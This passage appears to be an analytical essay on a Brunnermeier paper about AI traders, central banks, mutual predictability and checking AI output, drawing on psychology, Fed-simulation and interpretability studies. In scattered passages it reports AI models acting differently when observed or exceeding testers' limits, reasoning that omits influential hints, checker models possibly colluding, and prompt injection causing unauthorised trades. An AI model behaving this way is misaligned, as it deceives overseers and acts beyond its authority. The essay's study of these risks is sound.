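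Brunnermeier therefore thinks that the Lucas critique "bites twice". AI agents adapt to announced policies faster and more thoroughly than people do, which makes relationships estimated from past data less stable, and the usual remedy is unavailable. Economists can still study how agents respond to different inputs, stress-test several versions of a system, and build agent-based models, which are simulated markets where many traders follow and revise their own rules. But the results may change with the next version of the AI system, so he recommends such models for exploring scenarios and does not expect them to restore the missing understanding.

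Brunnermeier may be too pessimistic about profit as a stable goal for AI traders. An AI trader that pursued profit consistently would fit textbook economics better than a human trader who panics or holds on to losing shares out of pride. A firm whose system kept buying long-dated bonds as rates rose would lose money, and would presumably retrain or replace the system. Competition could then make the market as a whole behave as if its traders pursued profit, even if some systems did not. But this takes time, and a central bank has to make policy while the losses are still mounting.

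### Rajan's objections

Rajan asked whether the contest is between humans and AI or between two groups of humans who each use AI. A central bank can use AI to study traders, just as traders use it to study the bank. Brunnermeier writes in a parenthesis, without a separate argument, that market participants would keep an edge even then. Other parts of his paper offer some support. A central bank's speeches, minutes and past decisions are available as training data, while AI traders leave no comparably readable record. The bank's analysts also have to trust a tool whose reasoning they cannot follow. If they ask a panel of other AI systems to check it, they need a reason to trust the panel too.

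Traders cannot read their own AI systems either, but they have less need to understand them. A trading firm can judge a program largely by the money it makes over thousands of trades, and it doesn't have to explain those trades to the public. A central bank makes only a handful of rate decisions a year and has to justify them, and a parliament is unlikely to accept the system's track record as a sufficient reason. If traders do keep an edge when both sides have AI, the bank's public duties may explain it as much as the technology does.

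Rajan also questioned whether people are any less opaque or misaligned than AI. A bank's chief executive cannot know what her star trader is thinking, and he may care more about his bonus than about the bank. Finance already has safeguards against these problems, and many of them work without anyone understanding how the trader thinks. Capital, collateral and margins (deposits that traders put up against losses) protect a lender who has no idea why a trade went wrong. Managers with their own money at stake have a reason to be careful, and supervisors watch them. Competition, a diversity of participants, and limits on size and borrowing restrain a trader who is cleverer than everyone else.

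One reply is that human incentives are familiar. Brunnermeier notes that a trader who breaches a limit knows he risks dismissal or prosecution, whereas an AI system responds to its objective, training and operating constraints. But the firm that uses the system can still lose its capital or pay a fine, and Brunnermeier agrees that the firm remains accountable even if the system is opaque.

His better reply concerns measurement, because capital and margins are only as good as the risk measures behind them. One common measure, value at risk, gives the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, say on one day in 100, but not how large the losses are on those rare days. For example, a portfolio that earns a little on 199 days out of 200 and loses $500 million on the other would satisfy a limit on the one-in-100-day loss. An AI system told to earn as much as it can within the limit might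 find such a portfolio without any intention to deceive. Human managers find them too, as Rajan's own 2005 warning about rare but ruinous risks implies, so here AI would make an old problem worse.

Rajan's broadest doubt was whether AI would make things qualitatively different, given that the world and the people in it are "plenty complicated even today". Brunnermeier says in his abstract that it would, but later writes that it also matters "how asymmetric" the understanding is. This partly concedes that the difference is one of degree. A difference of degree can still have abrupt effects. A supervisor who needs two days to work out a new trading strategy can cope if strategies last for months, but will never catch up if they change every day.

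Rajan suggested that the real concern may be that AI will operate in ways nobody has yet contemplated. On this view, central banks should worry about novelty, whether or not AI can predict people. Brunnermeier's slides use Move 37 similarly, as a model for a trap that a central bank cannot understand in advance. To trap a central bank deliberately, however, AI traders would need a good forecast of its response as well as a surprising trade.

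## Whether AI reads people better than people read AI

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems forecast human decisions, mostly outside finance. The evidence on how well people forecast AI systems is more scattered, and some of the best comes from board games.

### Predicting choices in experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a version of Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on human choices. The data cover more than 10 million choices made by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. Many of the experiments were bandit tasks, in which a participant chooses repeatedly between slot machines and has to learn from her winnings which one pays best. The researchers wrote out each session as text, trained the model on data from 90 percent of the participants and tested it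 on data from the other 10 percent.

Before each choice, the model received the record of the session so far and gave a probability for each option. Its score was

average of −log p(the choice the person made)

so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44. Models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks scored 0.56, and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58. Converted back into probabilities, Centaur typically gave about 64 percent to the choice a person went on to make, against 57 percent for the specialised models. That is a clear improvement, and Centaur won in all but one experiment, but it still leaves a lot unpredicted. Some of the error is unavoidable because people choose partly at random, which gives some support to Rajan's suggestion that humans are opaque too.

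Definition 1 also requires predictions to hold up when circumstances change. Centaur still did well when the story around a familiar task changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and on a bandit task with three machines, a number missing from its training. It did less well when Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the instructions for the four tasks on which it fitted people best. It still beat the specialised models on all four tasks with the instructions deleted, and on two with everything deleted except the sequence of choices. Liu and Ding then replaced the instructions with an order to choose the option J every time. A person who received that order would press J, but Centaur went on predicting the original participants' choices well enough to beat the specialised models again. It did use the instructions to some extent, since it predicted best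 with the genuine ones.

Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, trace much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices. For example, someone who has just pressed the left button may be likely to press it again, whatever the task. When Xie and Zhu removed the choice history, Centaur did worse than the specialised models on some tasks. Similarly, a forecaster who has noticed that interest-rate cuts come in series will often be right until the central bank changes its policy.

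Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found another weakness in Centaur. They distinguish predicting a player's next choice, given all her earlier ones, from producing a whole sequence of choices that looks human. In one of their tasks, the first slot machine pays out 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, and after 50 rounds the odds swap without warning. A crude model that predicts the player will repeat her last choice will be right on most rounds, but it will hardly ever switch when it plays the game itself. Centaur predicted the next choices of simulated players well, but when it had to continue from its own choices, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all.

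The two research groups disagree about whether Centaur plays a second bandit task as people do. Binz and colleagues let it play unaided and found that it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored the machines in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues tracked its choices from round to round and found that it did not move from exploring to exploiting as people do.

A trader who wants to profit from the next rate decision only needs to predict one choice at a time. Leading a central bank into a trap over several months is harder, because the trader has to foresee a chain of decisions, and an early mistake throws off the later predictions. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a further criticism of Centaur, that a model can match human behaviour without sharing the mechanism behind it. This is a reasonable concern for psychologists, but it matters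 much less to a central banker whose decisions are being forecast.

### Assistants and individuals

Most people use language models that have been through post-training, a second stage that turns a predictor of text into a helpful assistant. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that this stage makes models worse at predicting people's responses. They compared models from three open families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo, before and after post-training, using Psych-201, their new dataset of almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. The decline averaged 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These effects are small, but within the Qwen family they grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. This is probably because developers train assistants to give correct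 answers even to questions that people often get wrong.

AI does learn about people from what they have written, as Brunnermeier argues, and models without post-training are still improving. But training a model to be useful can undo part of the gain. A trading firm could avoid this problem by training a model specifically to predict people. Centaur is such a model, and on tasks that were not in its training data, it outperformed the model it was built from by 0.28 standard deviations.

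Predicting a particular person is harder than predicting people in general. In the same study, telling the models a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire results made almost no difference to their predictions. "Digital twins", which imitate one person on the basis of a long record of her answers, do better. To score them, researchers often divide the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency when she answers the same questions again, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains. If she repeats 80 percent of her answers after two weeks and her twin gets 68 percent right, the twin scores 85 percent. (These figures are an illustration.)

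*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives results for two projects. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins from interviews and surveys, which scored 86 percent on questions from a long-running American social survey. The twins in the Twin-2K-500 project, which had more than 500 answers from each person, got 71.7 percent of answers right, or about 88 percent of the human benchmark, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers looked for. A twin can therefore reproduce most of someone's opinions and still fail to predict how she reacts when a question or situation changes, and those reactions matter more to traders who want to anticipate a central banker.

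### Simulating the Federal Reserve

*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) is the study closest to Brunnermeier's concern, and he cites an early version of it as something that could help traders. It simulates the Federal Open Market Committee, the twelve voting Federal Reserve officials who set the main US interest rate. Each simulated member is a copy of the language model GPT-4o given the biography, past leanings and recent statements of a real member. The members receive the economic data available at the time, and each recommends a rate. They then discuss the economy and the rate, in that order, the chair makes a proposal, and they vote.

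Kazinnik and Sinclair ran the simulation on 218 meetings between February 2000 and June 2026. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and "direction" means a hike, a cut or no change.

| Forecast | Average error, all meetings | Direction right, all meetings | Average error, 74 meetings with a change | Direction right, those 74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 basis points | 90.8% | 12.8 basis points | 91.9% |
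| Same opinions, combined by a voting formula | 7.5 | 93.1% | 13.6 | 90.5% |
| "No change" every time | 12.6 | 66.1% | 37.0 | 0% |
| A version of the Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28.4% | 35.0 | 66.2% |

The voting formula does about as well as the full discussion, so most of the accuracy comes from the members' individual recommendations. The model predicts well how each kind of official responds to economic data, which is what Brunnermeier means by knowing a reaction function.

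GPT-4o's training data presumably covered most of these decisions, and the model could recall 97 percent of them when asked directly. Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that the simulation did not rely on this memory. Its average error was 8.2 basis points for meetings before the training data ended in October 2023 and 9.1 for the 22 meetings after that. Nine of the ten largest errors also came at meetings whose outcome the model could recall. In an earlier test, Sinclair ran the simulation hours before the Fed met in July 2025, according to George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes*. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025) reports that it settled on 4.42 percent, inside the 4.25 to 4.50 percent range that the Fed then left unchanged, as most investors had expected.

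A second simulated committee had similar results. Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FedSight AI*, report that it was right for 15 of the 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024 (93.75 percent). Guessing "no change" every time would have been right for nine.

These results are impressive, but they don't show that AI would give traders a new advantage. Traders already use futures to bet on the Fed's next decision, but Kazinnik and Sinclair don't compare their forecasts with futures prices. They also restart the simulation before each meeting with the actual interest rate and the Fed's latest statement, so they test forecasts only one meeting ahead.

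The simulation was least accurate when the Fed changed rates sharply, usually predicting the direction correctly but not the size. In 2022 it repeatedly predicted rises of about half a point when the Fed raised rates by three-quarters of a point. Before the emergency cut of March 2020 it predicted a rate of 0.78 percent, but the Fed cut to almost zero. Brunnermeier's traps depend on emergencies, when a central bank has to decide quickly whether to rescue a market, and a trader who misjudges the size of the rescue can lose a lot of money.

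Definition 1 would also require the simulation to be right about situations the Fed has not yet faced. Kazinnik and Sinclair use the simulation to study such situations. In one experiment, a president publicly demands a cut of a full point, and the simulated committee lowers its rate by about a tenth of a point. They find the result consistent with what historians know of Richard Nixon's pressure on the Fed before the 1972 election. But one episode cannot confirm the size of the cut, and neither can the simulation's record on ordinary meetings.

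### What people can see inside a model

One of Centaur's tests is also relevant to the other half of the definition. In an earlier experiment with four economic games, people predicted the moves of other humans better than those of an artificial agent whose choices had similar overall statistics. Binz and colleagues gave Centaur the same task, and it predicted 64 percent of the human moves but only 35 percent of the artificial ones. This supports Brunnermeier's view that people misread agents that do not think as they do. It also suggests that an AI system trained to think like people may be no better than they are at reading other machines.

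People may read AI better if they can look inside the model. Brunnermeier acknowledges that researchers have found recognisable features in large models, meaning patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how such features combine to produce an answer. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered Austin. When they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is the kind of explanation Woodward asks for, because it identifies something that changes the outcome when someone intervenes on it. But the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a decision to sell bonds may depend on thousands of pages of news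 and data.

The same study found that Claude misdescribed how it did a sum. It added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this record can leave out something that influenced the answer. Brunnermeier recommends testing the record, for instance by varying the inputs. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran such a test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in about 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may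 not hold for current models. A suspicious reason in the record is still worth a supervisor's investigation, but finding none is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### When the goal is the wrong one

People can often predict a system they cannot see into if they know its objective. Misalignment makes this harder, and Brunnermeier distinguishes two forms. In outer misalignment, the objective people wrote down is not quite what they wanted. In inner misalignment, the system learns a different objective from the one they trained it on. He gives a hypothetical financial example of each.

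The trading system that learned to hold long-dated bonds is a case of inner misalignment. Its record from the years of falling rates cannot reveal this, because a system pursuing the intended goal would have made the same trades. A tester might reveal it by feeding the system invented data in which rates rise steadily and seeing whether it sells. This would be a much better way to find out than real trading, where its bonds might lose, say, 8 percent for every one-point rise in rates. She does not have to understand the network to run this test, but she does have to think of interest rates. The system may have learned other patterns from the same decades, such as low inflation or growing world trade, and she can only reverse the ones she thinks of.

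The system that meets a value-at-risk limit while taking on the risk of rare, large losses is a case of outer misalignment. People are in a better position here because the flaw is in a rule that anyone can read. A regulator who knows that the limit ignores the size of the rarest losses can predict that a system told to maximise earnings will take on such risks, even if she doesn't know which trades it will choose. She can also switch to expected shortfall, which averages the losses on the worst days. For the earlier portfolio, which loses $500 million on one day in 200, expected shortfall over the worst 1 percent of days is about $250 million, because that 1 percent is two days in 200 and the large loss falls on one of them.

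This second example is weak support for the claim that people cannot anticipate AI. It shows that they can sometimes predict a machine's misbehaviour from its instructions, and that problems arise when they haven't read their own rule carefully enough. Inner misalignment is the more serious difficulty, and testing may not always expose it. Brunnermeier cites safety tests in which AI models behaved differently when they appeared to be observed, or went beyond what the testers had allowed.

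### Learning from the machine, and beating it

A study of Go that Brunnermeier cites suggests that people can catch up with AI. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues judged the quality of more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 by comparing each with a modern Go program's choice. The quality of human play rose markedly after AlphaGo appeared. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and a larger share of these were good than before. Brunnermeier mentions the study as a sign that AI can teach people. It is also evidence that an asymmetry can shrink without anyone fully explaining how the program works, since the players learned largely from its moves and evaluations.

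Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to speed this up in chess, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They searched inside AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing itself, for concepts missing from human games, and checked whether each could be taught to another program. They then gave four leading grandmasters puzzles that illustrated the concepts, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them on new puzzles. All four did better than before. Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and the researchers had kept only the concepts that seemed teachable. Still, people could learn at least some of the concepts that had been missing from human games, which is hard to reconcile with Brunnermeier's phrase "even in principle".

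Work on KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, raises a different doubt. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to find KataGo's weaknesses. This attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it lost to human amateurs. Its main trick was to let KataGo form a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not respond until it was too late to save the stones. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick and beat KataGo in more than nine games out of ten without a computer's help. A follow-up study in 2024 tested three defences, and new attackers overcame all of them.

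KataGo failed to understand positions of this kind under Definition 1, because a correct refinement of its judgement, in this case following the position a few moves further, turns "winning" into "losing". Its judgement of ordinary positions could still pass the test. The attack also worked against other strong programs, though nobody tried it on AlphaGo. Brunnermeier infers from AlphaGo's success with Move 37 that it had a deeper understanding of the game. The result weakens that inference, because it shows that a program can play better than every human and still have gaps that a human can exploit.

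A central bank would struggle to copy this success. The researchers had KataGo's code and could play against it millions of times, whereas trading firms keep their systems secret and revise them often. Supervisors with a legal right to test a firm's system would be in a much better position, and they could use AI to search for its weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues did. People on both sides would then be using AI, as in the kind of contest Rajan described.

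### Where each half holds

Psychology experiments partly support the first half of Definition 2. AI predicts a person's next choice better than specialised theories do, but its advantage is less reliable when the task changes or the forecast covers many steps. People seem to find artificial agents harder to predict than other people, though the evidence from the four economic games involves an agent far simpler than a modern trading system.

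Board games give good evidence that people read AI poorly, but only at first. Experts misread the programs, then learned from them, and in KataGo's case found a way to beat them. The games give much less evidence that AI reads people well, because a program can win without predicting its opponent.

People can trace how language models reach some simple answers, but they cannot yet rely on the models' own explanations of complicated ones. The claim that people read AI poorly therefore holds for many decisions of the kind finance would delegate, although people may still predict the overall result when they know the AI's objective and limits.

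The claim that AI can predict central bankers is well supported for routine rate decisions but poorly supported for emergencies. The claim that people struggle to predict AI is plausible, but the evidence comes from games and laboratory tests, and none of these studies measures how well a central bank can forecast a market full of AI traders.

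## Trust in experts and the checking of AI output

A person who cannot understand an AI system may still be able to rely on somebody who can. Brunnermeier writes on one of his slides that "it is enough to trust someone who understands".

Under Brunnermeier's Definition 3, a group understands something, relative to a question, if its members' partial pictures of the world, combined by trustworthy institutions, jointly pass the test of Definition 1. Each member must be justified in trusting those institutions. Trust is justified when each part is understood by at least one member and the institutions can evaluate performance, detect deviations and impose consequences.

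A couple buying a house may be unable to judge the state of the roof or the seller's legal title, but a surveyor and a lawyer can. The couple have good reason to rely on the surveyor because a second surveyor could repeat her inspection, her professional body could discover if she had never visited the house, and a court could make her pay for the damage. None of these people knows everything relevant, but together they can judge whether the purchase is sound. Brunnermeier calls this societal understanding when the group is society as a whole. He counts only humans as members of the group. Otherwise, an AI system's understanding could satisfy the first condition even if no person could follow it.

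### Aspirin

Brunnermeier uses aspirin as his example of justified trust without an explanation. Bayer registered the trademark in 1899 (Fijałkowski, Skubiszewska and colleagues, 2022, *Acetylsalicylic Acid–Primus Inter Pares in Pharmacology*), and Vane explained how the drug works in 1971. Brunnermeier counts aspirin as understood even in the decades before that explanation. A doctor needed to know whether a tablet would bring down a fever, and she could tell from the record of earlier patients that it would. Vane's explanation added correct detail about the body's chemistry but did not change her answer, and Definition 1 requires only that such detail leave the answer unchanged. Trust was also justified because a drug cannot fabricate evidence about itself and society had reason to trust the scientific institutions that studied it.

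Brunnermeier adds that the explanation did not alter how doctors prescribed the drug. This is true of prescriptions for headaches but not for preventing heart attacks. According to *The Road to Low-Dose Aspirin Therapy for the Prevention of Preeclampsia*, the case for low doses began with discoveries in the 1970s about two substances, one that promotes blood clots and one that hinders them. The body needs the same enzyme to make both, and aspirin disables that enzyme. Platelets, which make the clot-promoting substance, cannot replace the enzyme because they have no nucleus, but the cells lining the blood vessels, which make the other substance, can. A low dose therefore reduces clotting, and by the 1980s doctors were using it to prevent second heart attacks. Definition 1 can accommodate this because it applies to one question at a time. In 1950 society understood aspirin as a remedy for fever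 but did not know what dose would protect a heart patient.

The case of Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages children's livers and brains, is harder to reconcile with Brunnermeier's claim. *Studying the Evolving Knowledge of Adverse Drug Reactions* describes a 1965 letter that suggested a link with salicylates, the family of drugs that includes aspirin. A comparison of seven sick children with 16 others confirmed the link only in 1980. Regulators in many countries then advised against giving these drugs to young children, although nobody knew the mechanism. *Learning Lessons from Adverse Drug Reactions in Children* reports a large fall in cases afterwards.

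The institutions worked in this case, since people detected a harm and acted on it without an explanation. But aspirin had been on sale for about 80 years by then, and its long record of success had hidden an exception. The drug stayed the same while researchers gathered evidence, but an AI adviser that its developer updates every few months might be a different product by the time anyone confirmed the harm.

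### Proofs that nobody has absorbed

A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line even if no mathematician can explain it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) argues that such a proof is incomplete. He divides problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI has sped up the first two, but the later ones depend on people, so Tao expects "proof indigestion". An online database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already contains dozens of AI-generated submissions. For many of them, no expert has volunteered to vouch for the proof, and some submitters have said they aren't qualified to do so.

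Brunnermeier cites the lecture behind Tao's essay and concludes that a verified proof nobody can absorb is correct but remains outside collective understanding, since no member of the community holds that part of the map. His own definition, however, makes the answer depend on the question. People who understand the checking program can settle whether the theorem is true, and no further detail would change the result. The theorem is then in the same position as aspirin in 1950, and a bank that uses it to price a contract needs only that answer. But nobody can say whether the same method would solve neighbouring problems, which mathematicians need to know if they want to build on the theorem.

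### How AI could weaken the arrangement

A client may not follow a human adviser's reasons for recommending a pension fund, but another adviser or an expert witness can reconstruct them. If an AI system makes the recommendation, there may be nobody who can. A good track record can still justify trust, as it did for aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked. A bank could similarly leave a credit-scoring model unchanged for several years, compare its scores with actual defaults and rely on that record, though the record would be much less useful once the bank updated the model.

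With AI, a fraudster can produce a plausible research note or audit trail in minutes, which makes the record less reliable and harms honest experts as well as the people he deceives. If investors cannot tell careful research from invented research, they will pay an average price for both, and careful analysts may leave the business, as owners of good used cars leave the market in Akerlof's model. The danger is greater when an AI agent has authority to trade, because a hidden instruction in a document it reads can cause an unauthorised trade before anybody has looked at the document.

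### Checking as the bottleneck

Even when no one intends to deceive, AI output can overwhelm the people who have to check it. Checking is usually easier than creating, just as a sudoku takes less time to check than to solve. Brunnermeier, citing *The Verification Hill* (2026) by the economist Rohit Lamba, argues that checking will still become the bottleneck because AI makes creation almost effortless. Each product may still take less work to check than to create, but there will be far more products to check. He thinks the underlying shortage is of understanding, since a machine or a fraudster can generate content without any, while checking it requires at least some.

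Suppose firms need 400 hours to design an investment product and a supervisor needs 10 hours to check it. With 2,000 new products a year, the checks take 20,000 hours. If AI cuts the design time to 20 hours and the firms keep the same staff, they can launch 40,000 products a year, and the checks take 400,000 hours. But if AI also cuts each check to half an hour, the total falls back to 20,000 hours.

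The bottleneck therefore appears only if checking speeds up less than creation. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base their theory in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* on this assumption. They call the distance between what AI agents can do and what people have the resources to verify the "Measurability Gap", and regard verification as the binding constraint on growth. People may also check less than they could. Fahn and Li point out that employers reward visible output such as documents and slides, while careful checking is slow and largely invisible.

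Tao describes a trial in research mathematics in which four AI systems attempted ten problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Together they solved seven to a publishable standard or close to it, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Experts then had to referee the solutions by hand.

Brunnermeier points out that AI improves fastest where checking is easy, because a system can try an idea, test it, learn from the result and repeat. He therefore expects the gap in understanding to widen fastest in mathematics and coding, and in the parts of finance that rely on mathematics.

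A wide gap does little harm to trust, however, if people can still check the answers. A company that buys a currency hedge designed by AI can test how the hedge would have performed over the past ten years, even if it doesn't understand the design. The gap is more worrying when two sides compete and only one gets quick feedback. A trading firm may learn within weeks whether a strategy makes money, while a central bank may wait years to learn whether an interest-rate decision was right. AI could then improve much faster at the trader's task than at the central bank's.

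### Marks of origin

Proof of where a document came from could replace some of the checking. A central bank could keep one digital key secret, publish a matching one, and use the secret key to compute a signature from the exact text of each announcement. Anyone with the public key could then confirm that the text came from the bank unaltered. If the bank signed everything it published, traders could reject a forged announcement of an emergency rate cut within seconds. Brunnermeier also mentions watermarks, which are embedded in the content itself, and C2PA, a technical standard for recording who or what produced a file.

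These marks show where content came from, not whether it is true, so a genuine bank can put a valid signature on terrible advice. Fraudsters can also strip or forge some marks, and the organisation that issues them may have poor incentives, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008. Brunnermeier compares a watermark to an audited financial statement. The comparison overstates what a watermark provides, because watermarking involves no check like an auditor's examination of the figures. The marks contribute to justified trust mainly by helping a client or a court establish whom to hold responsible.

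### Panels of AI checkers

Brunnermeier uses the term "swarm validation" for a remedy that does examine the content. A panel of AI systems votes on whether, say, an automated adviser's recommendation is suitable, and a person acts on the verdict without following the reasoning. This works only if the checkers do not all make the same mistakes. Statisticians can express how much a panel is worth as an equivalent number of independent checkers:

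effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the formula, n is the number of checkers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the checkers always go wrong together. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If the checkers are equally reliable, averaging n independent errors divides the variance by n, and any correlation between the errors multiplies that reduced variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

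For example, 100 checkers with an error correlation (ρ) of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about 9.2. Adding more checkers soon helps very little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 when the correlation is 0.1.

Existing models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

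Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, against 71.8 percent for its best member. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes did not help much. The task was unusually hard, though, because people disagree about many of the sentences.

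Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A mixed panel of six leading models and five weaker ones was equivalent to 3.8. Its majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models (91.5 percent against 93.3), although it was more accurate on a second set of questions about safety (71.3 percent against 68.0). Diversity is valuable, as Brunnermeier argues, but a supervisor who chose a panel for its diversity alone could get a less accurate one.

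Brunnermeier also worries that checkers might collude, passing work they should flag. They might do so strategically or because they share blind spots. People would find this hard to notice because the checks happen between machines, at machine speed. He expects diversity to help too, since dissimilar systems would be less able to predict one another.

### Who checks the checkers

A person who cannot judge one AI adviser is no better able to judge a hundred AI checkers, and adding a second panel to check the first would repeat the problem. Brunnermeier tentatively proposes a supervised, auditable market for checking, in which the supervisor deliberately maintains diversity. The supervisor would still need a way to audit that market.

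She could test the panel by mixing 50 products with known flaws in with the genuine applications. If the panel misses 15 of them, she can estimate that it misses about 30 percent of similar flaws, without having to follow its reasoning. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set of examples for much the same purpose, to estimate each judge's accuracy and to find the errors that judges share.

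This stops the regress for flaws that people know how to plant. It doesn't help with flaws that nobody has thought of, and it will mislead the supervisor if the checkers recognise the test. It also saves only a limited amount of human work. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, a supervisor who uses it still needs at least half as many cases with known answers as one who doesn't, whatever the statistical correction.

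### Relying on AI advice

Brunnermeier expects AI to erode trust in experts, at least at first, but he presents no measurements of it. Trust could also stay the same but become unjustified, if people keep relying on advice that nobody checks properly.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Zhang and Deniz in which workers relied more on AI advice for harder tasks, even though the advice was less accurate there. It also cites Gaube and colleagues (2021) for the finding that people under a heavy workload oversee AI less, just when its errors need more scrutiny. Neither study measures trust in auditors, financial advisers or central banks, and both predate today's AI systems. If investors behave the same way, they will rely most on AI when choosing complicated products, where its advice is most likely to be wrong. A survey showing that people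 still trust their bank would not rule out this problem.

### AI as a checker and teacher

Brunnermeier accepts that AI can also strengthen checking, and adds that it may solve old puzzles and teach people new things, as it did with Go players. He still expects the harmful effects to dominate at first, but gives no evidence for this.

*LLM verification* (2025) argues that AI checking will bring the largest benefits where checking now takes a lot of work, such as judging whether an academic paper is good or a program meets its specification. Even an imperfect checker can be useful in these areas. A supervisor with time to read one prospectus in fifty would do better to read those an AI system had flagged than to pick them at random, provided she still sampled some of the others. Tao takes a similar view of academic journals. He would let AI tools filter out badly prepared submissions but not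 replace human referees.

Formal verification is a more reliable check. A programmer states a claim in an exact language, an AI system searches for a proof, and a conventional program checks every step. People can understand that program, and it does not miss the same errors as the language model, so they don't need an endless series of AI systems to check one another. In a research plan for the British agency ARIA, Ammann (2026) proposes using AI to extend these methods far beyond their present scope, because AI agents write software faster than it can be verified.

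In finance, proofs could work for questions that people can state exactly. A firm might prove that its trading program can never exceed a given position limit. The proof would not show that the limit was well chosen.

Explanation is harder to automate. Tao finds that AI-written proofs have nearly flawless grammar but often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the original ones. He also thinks a polished text can be hard to learn from, even when it is easy to read, if it lacks the signs of difficulty that a person leaves in a proof, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful step.

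Tao's rule of thumb is that mathematicians should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Following it would slow new results to a pace that people can absorb. Mathematicians could adopt the rule through their journals, but a trading firm that waited until its staff could explain every strategy would lose business to rivals that did not wait.

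## Prices that are harder to read

A trading firm rarely explains its strategy to outsiders, but they can learn from the prices its trades move. Friedrich Hayek described this benefit of prices in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), using the example of tin. If a mine fails or somebody finds a new use for tin, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, although most of them don't know why the price rose.

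An investor in a tin-mining company needs to know more than manufacturers who use tin do. A new use for tin and a collapse at the company's mine would both make tin more expensive, but the first would raise the company's profits and the second would probably lower them. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz modelled a similar problem in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Some of their traders pay for research on an asset, and the rest try to infer the results from the price. When the research is encouraging, the informed traders buy and the price rises. But the price also rises when the asset is scarce, so the other traders can't be sure what the research found. If they could be sure, nobody would pay for research, because anyone could infer the results from the price for free, and the price would then no longer reflect any research.

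The uninformed traders in this model know the rule that connects research, supply and price, but not the facts that go into it. Brunnermeier argues that once AI agents do much of the trading, people will no longer know the rule either.

### From the price back to the news

On his slides, Brunnermeier writes the price as a function of what traders know. Anyone who wants to learn from the price has to run that function backwards. A simple version, which is an illustration and not in the paper, is

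price move = β × signal

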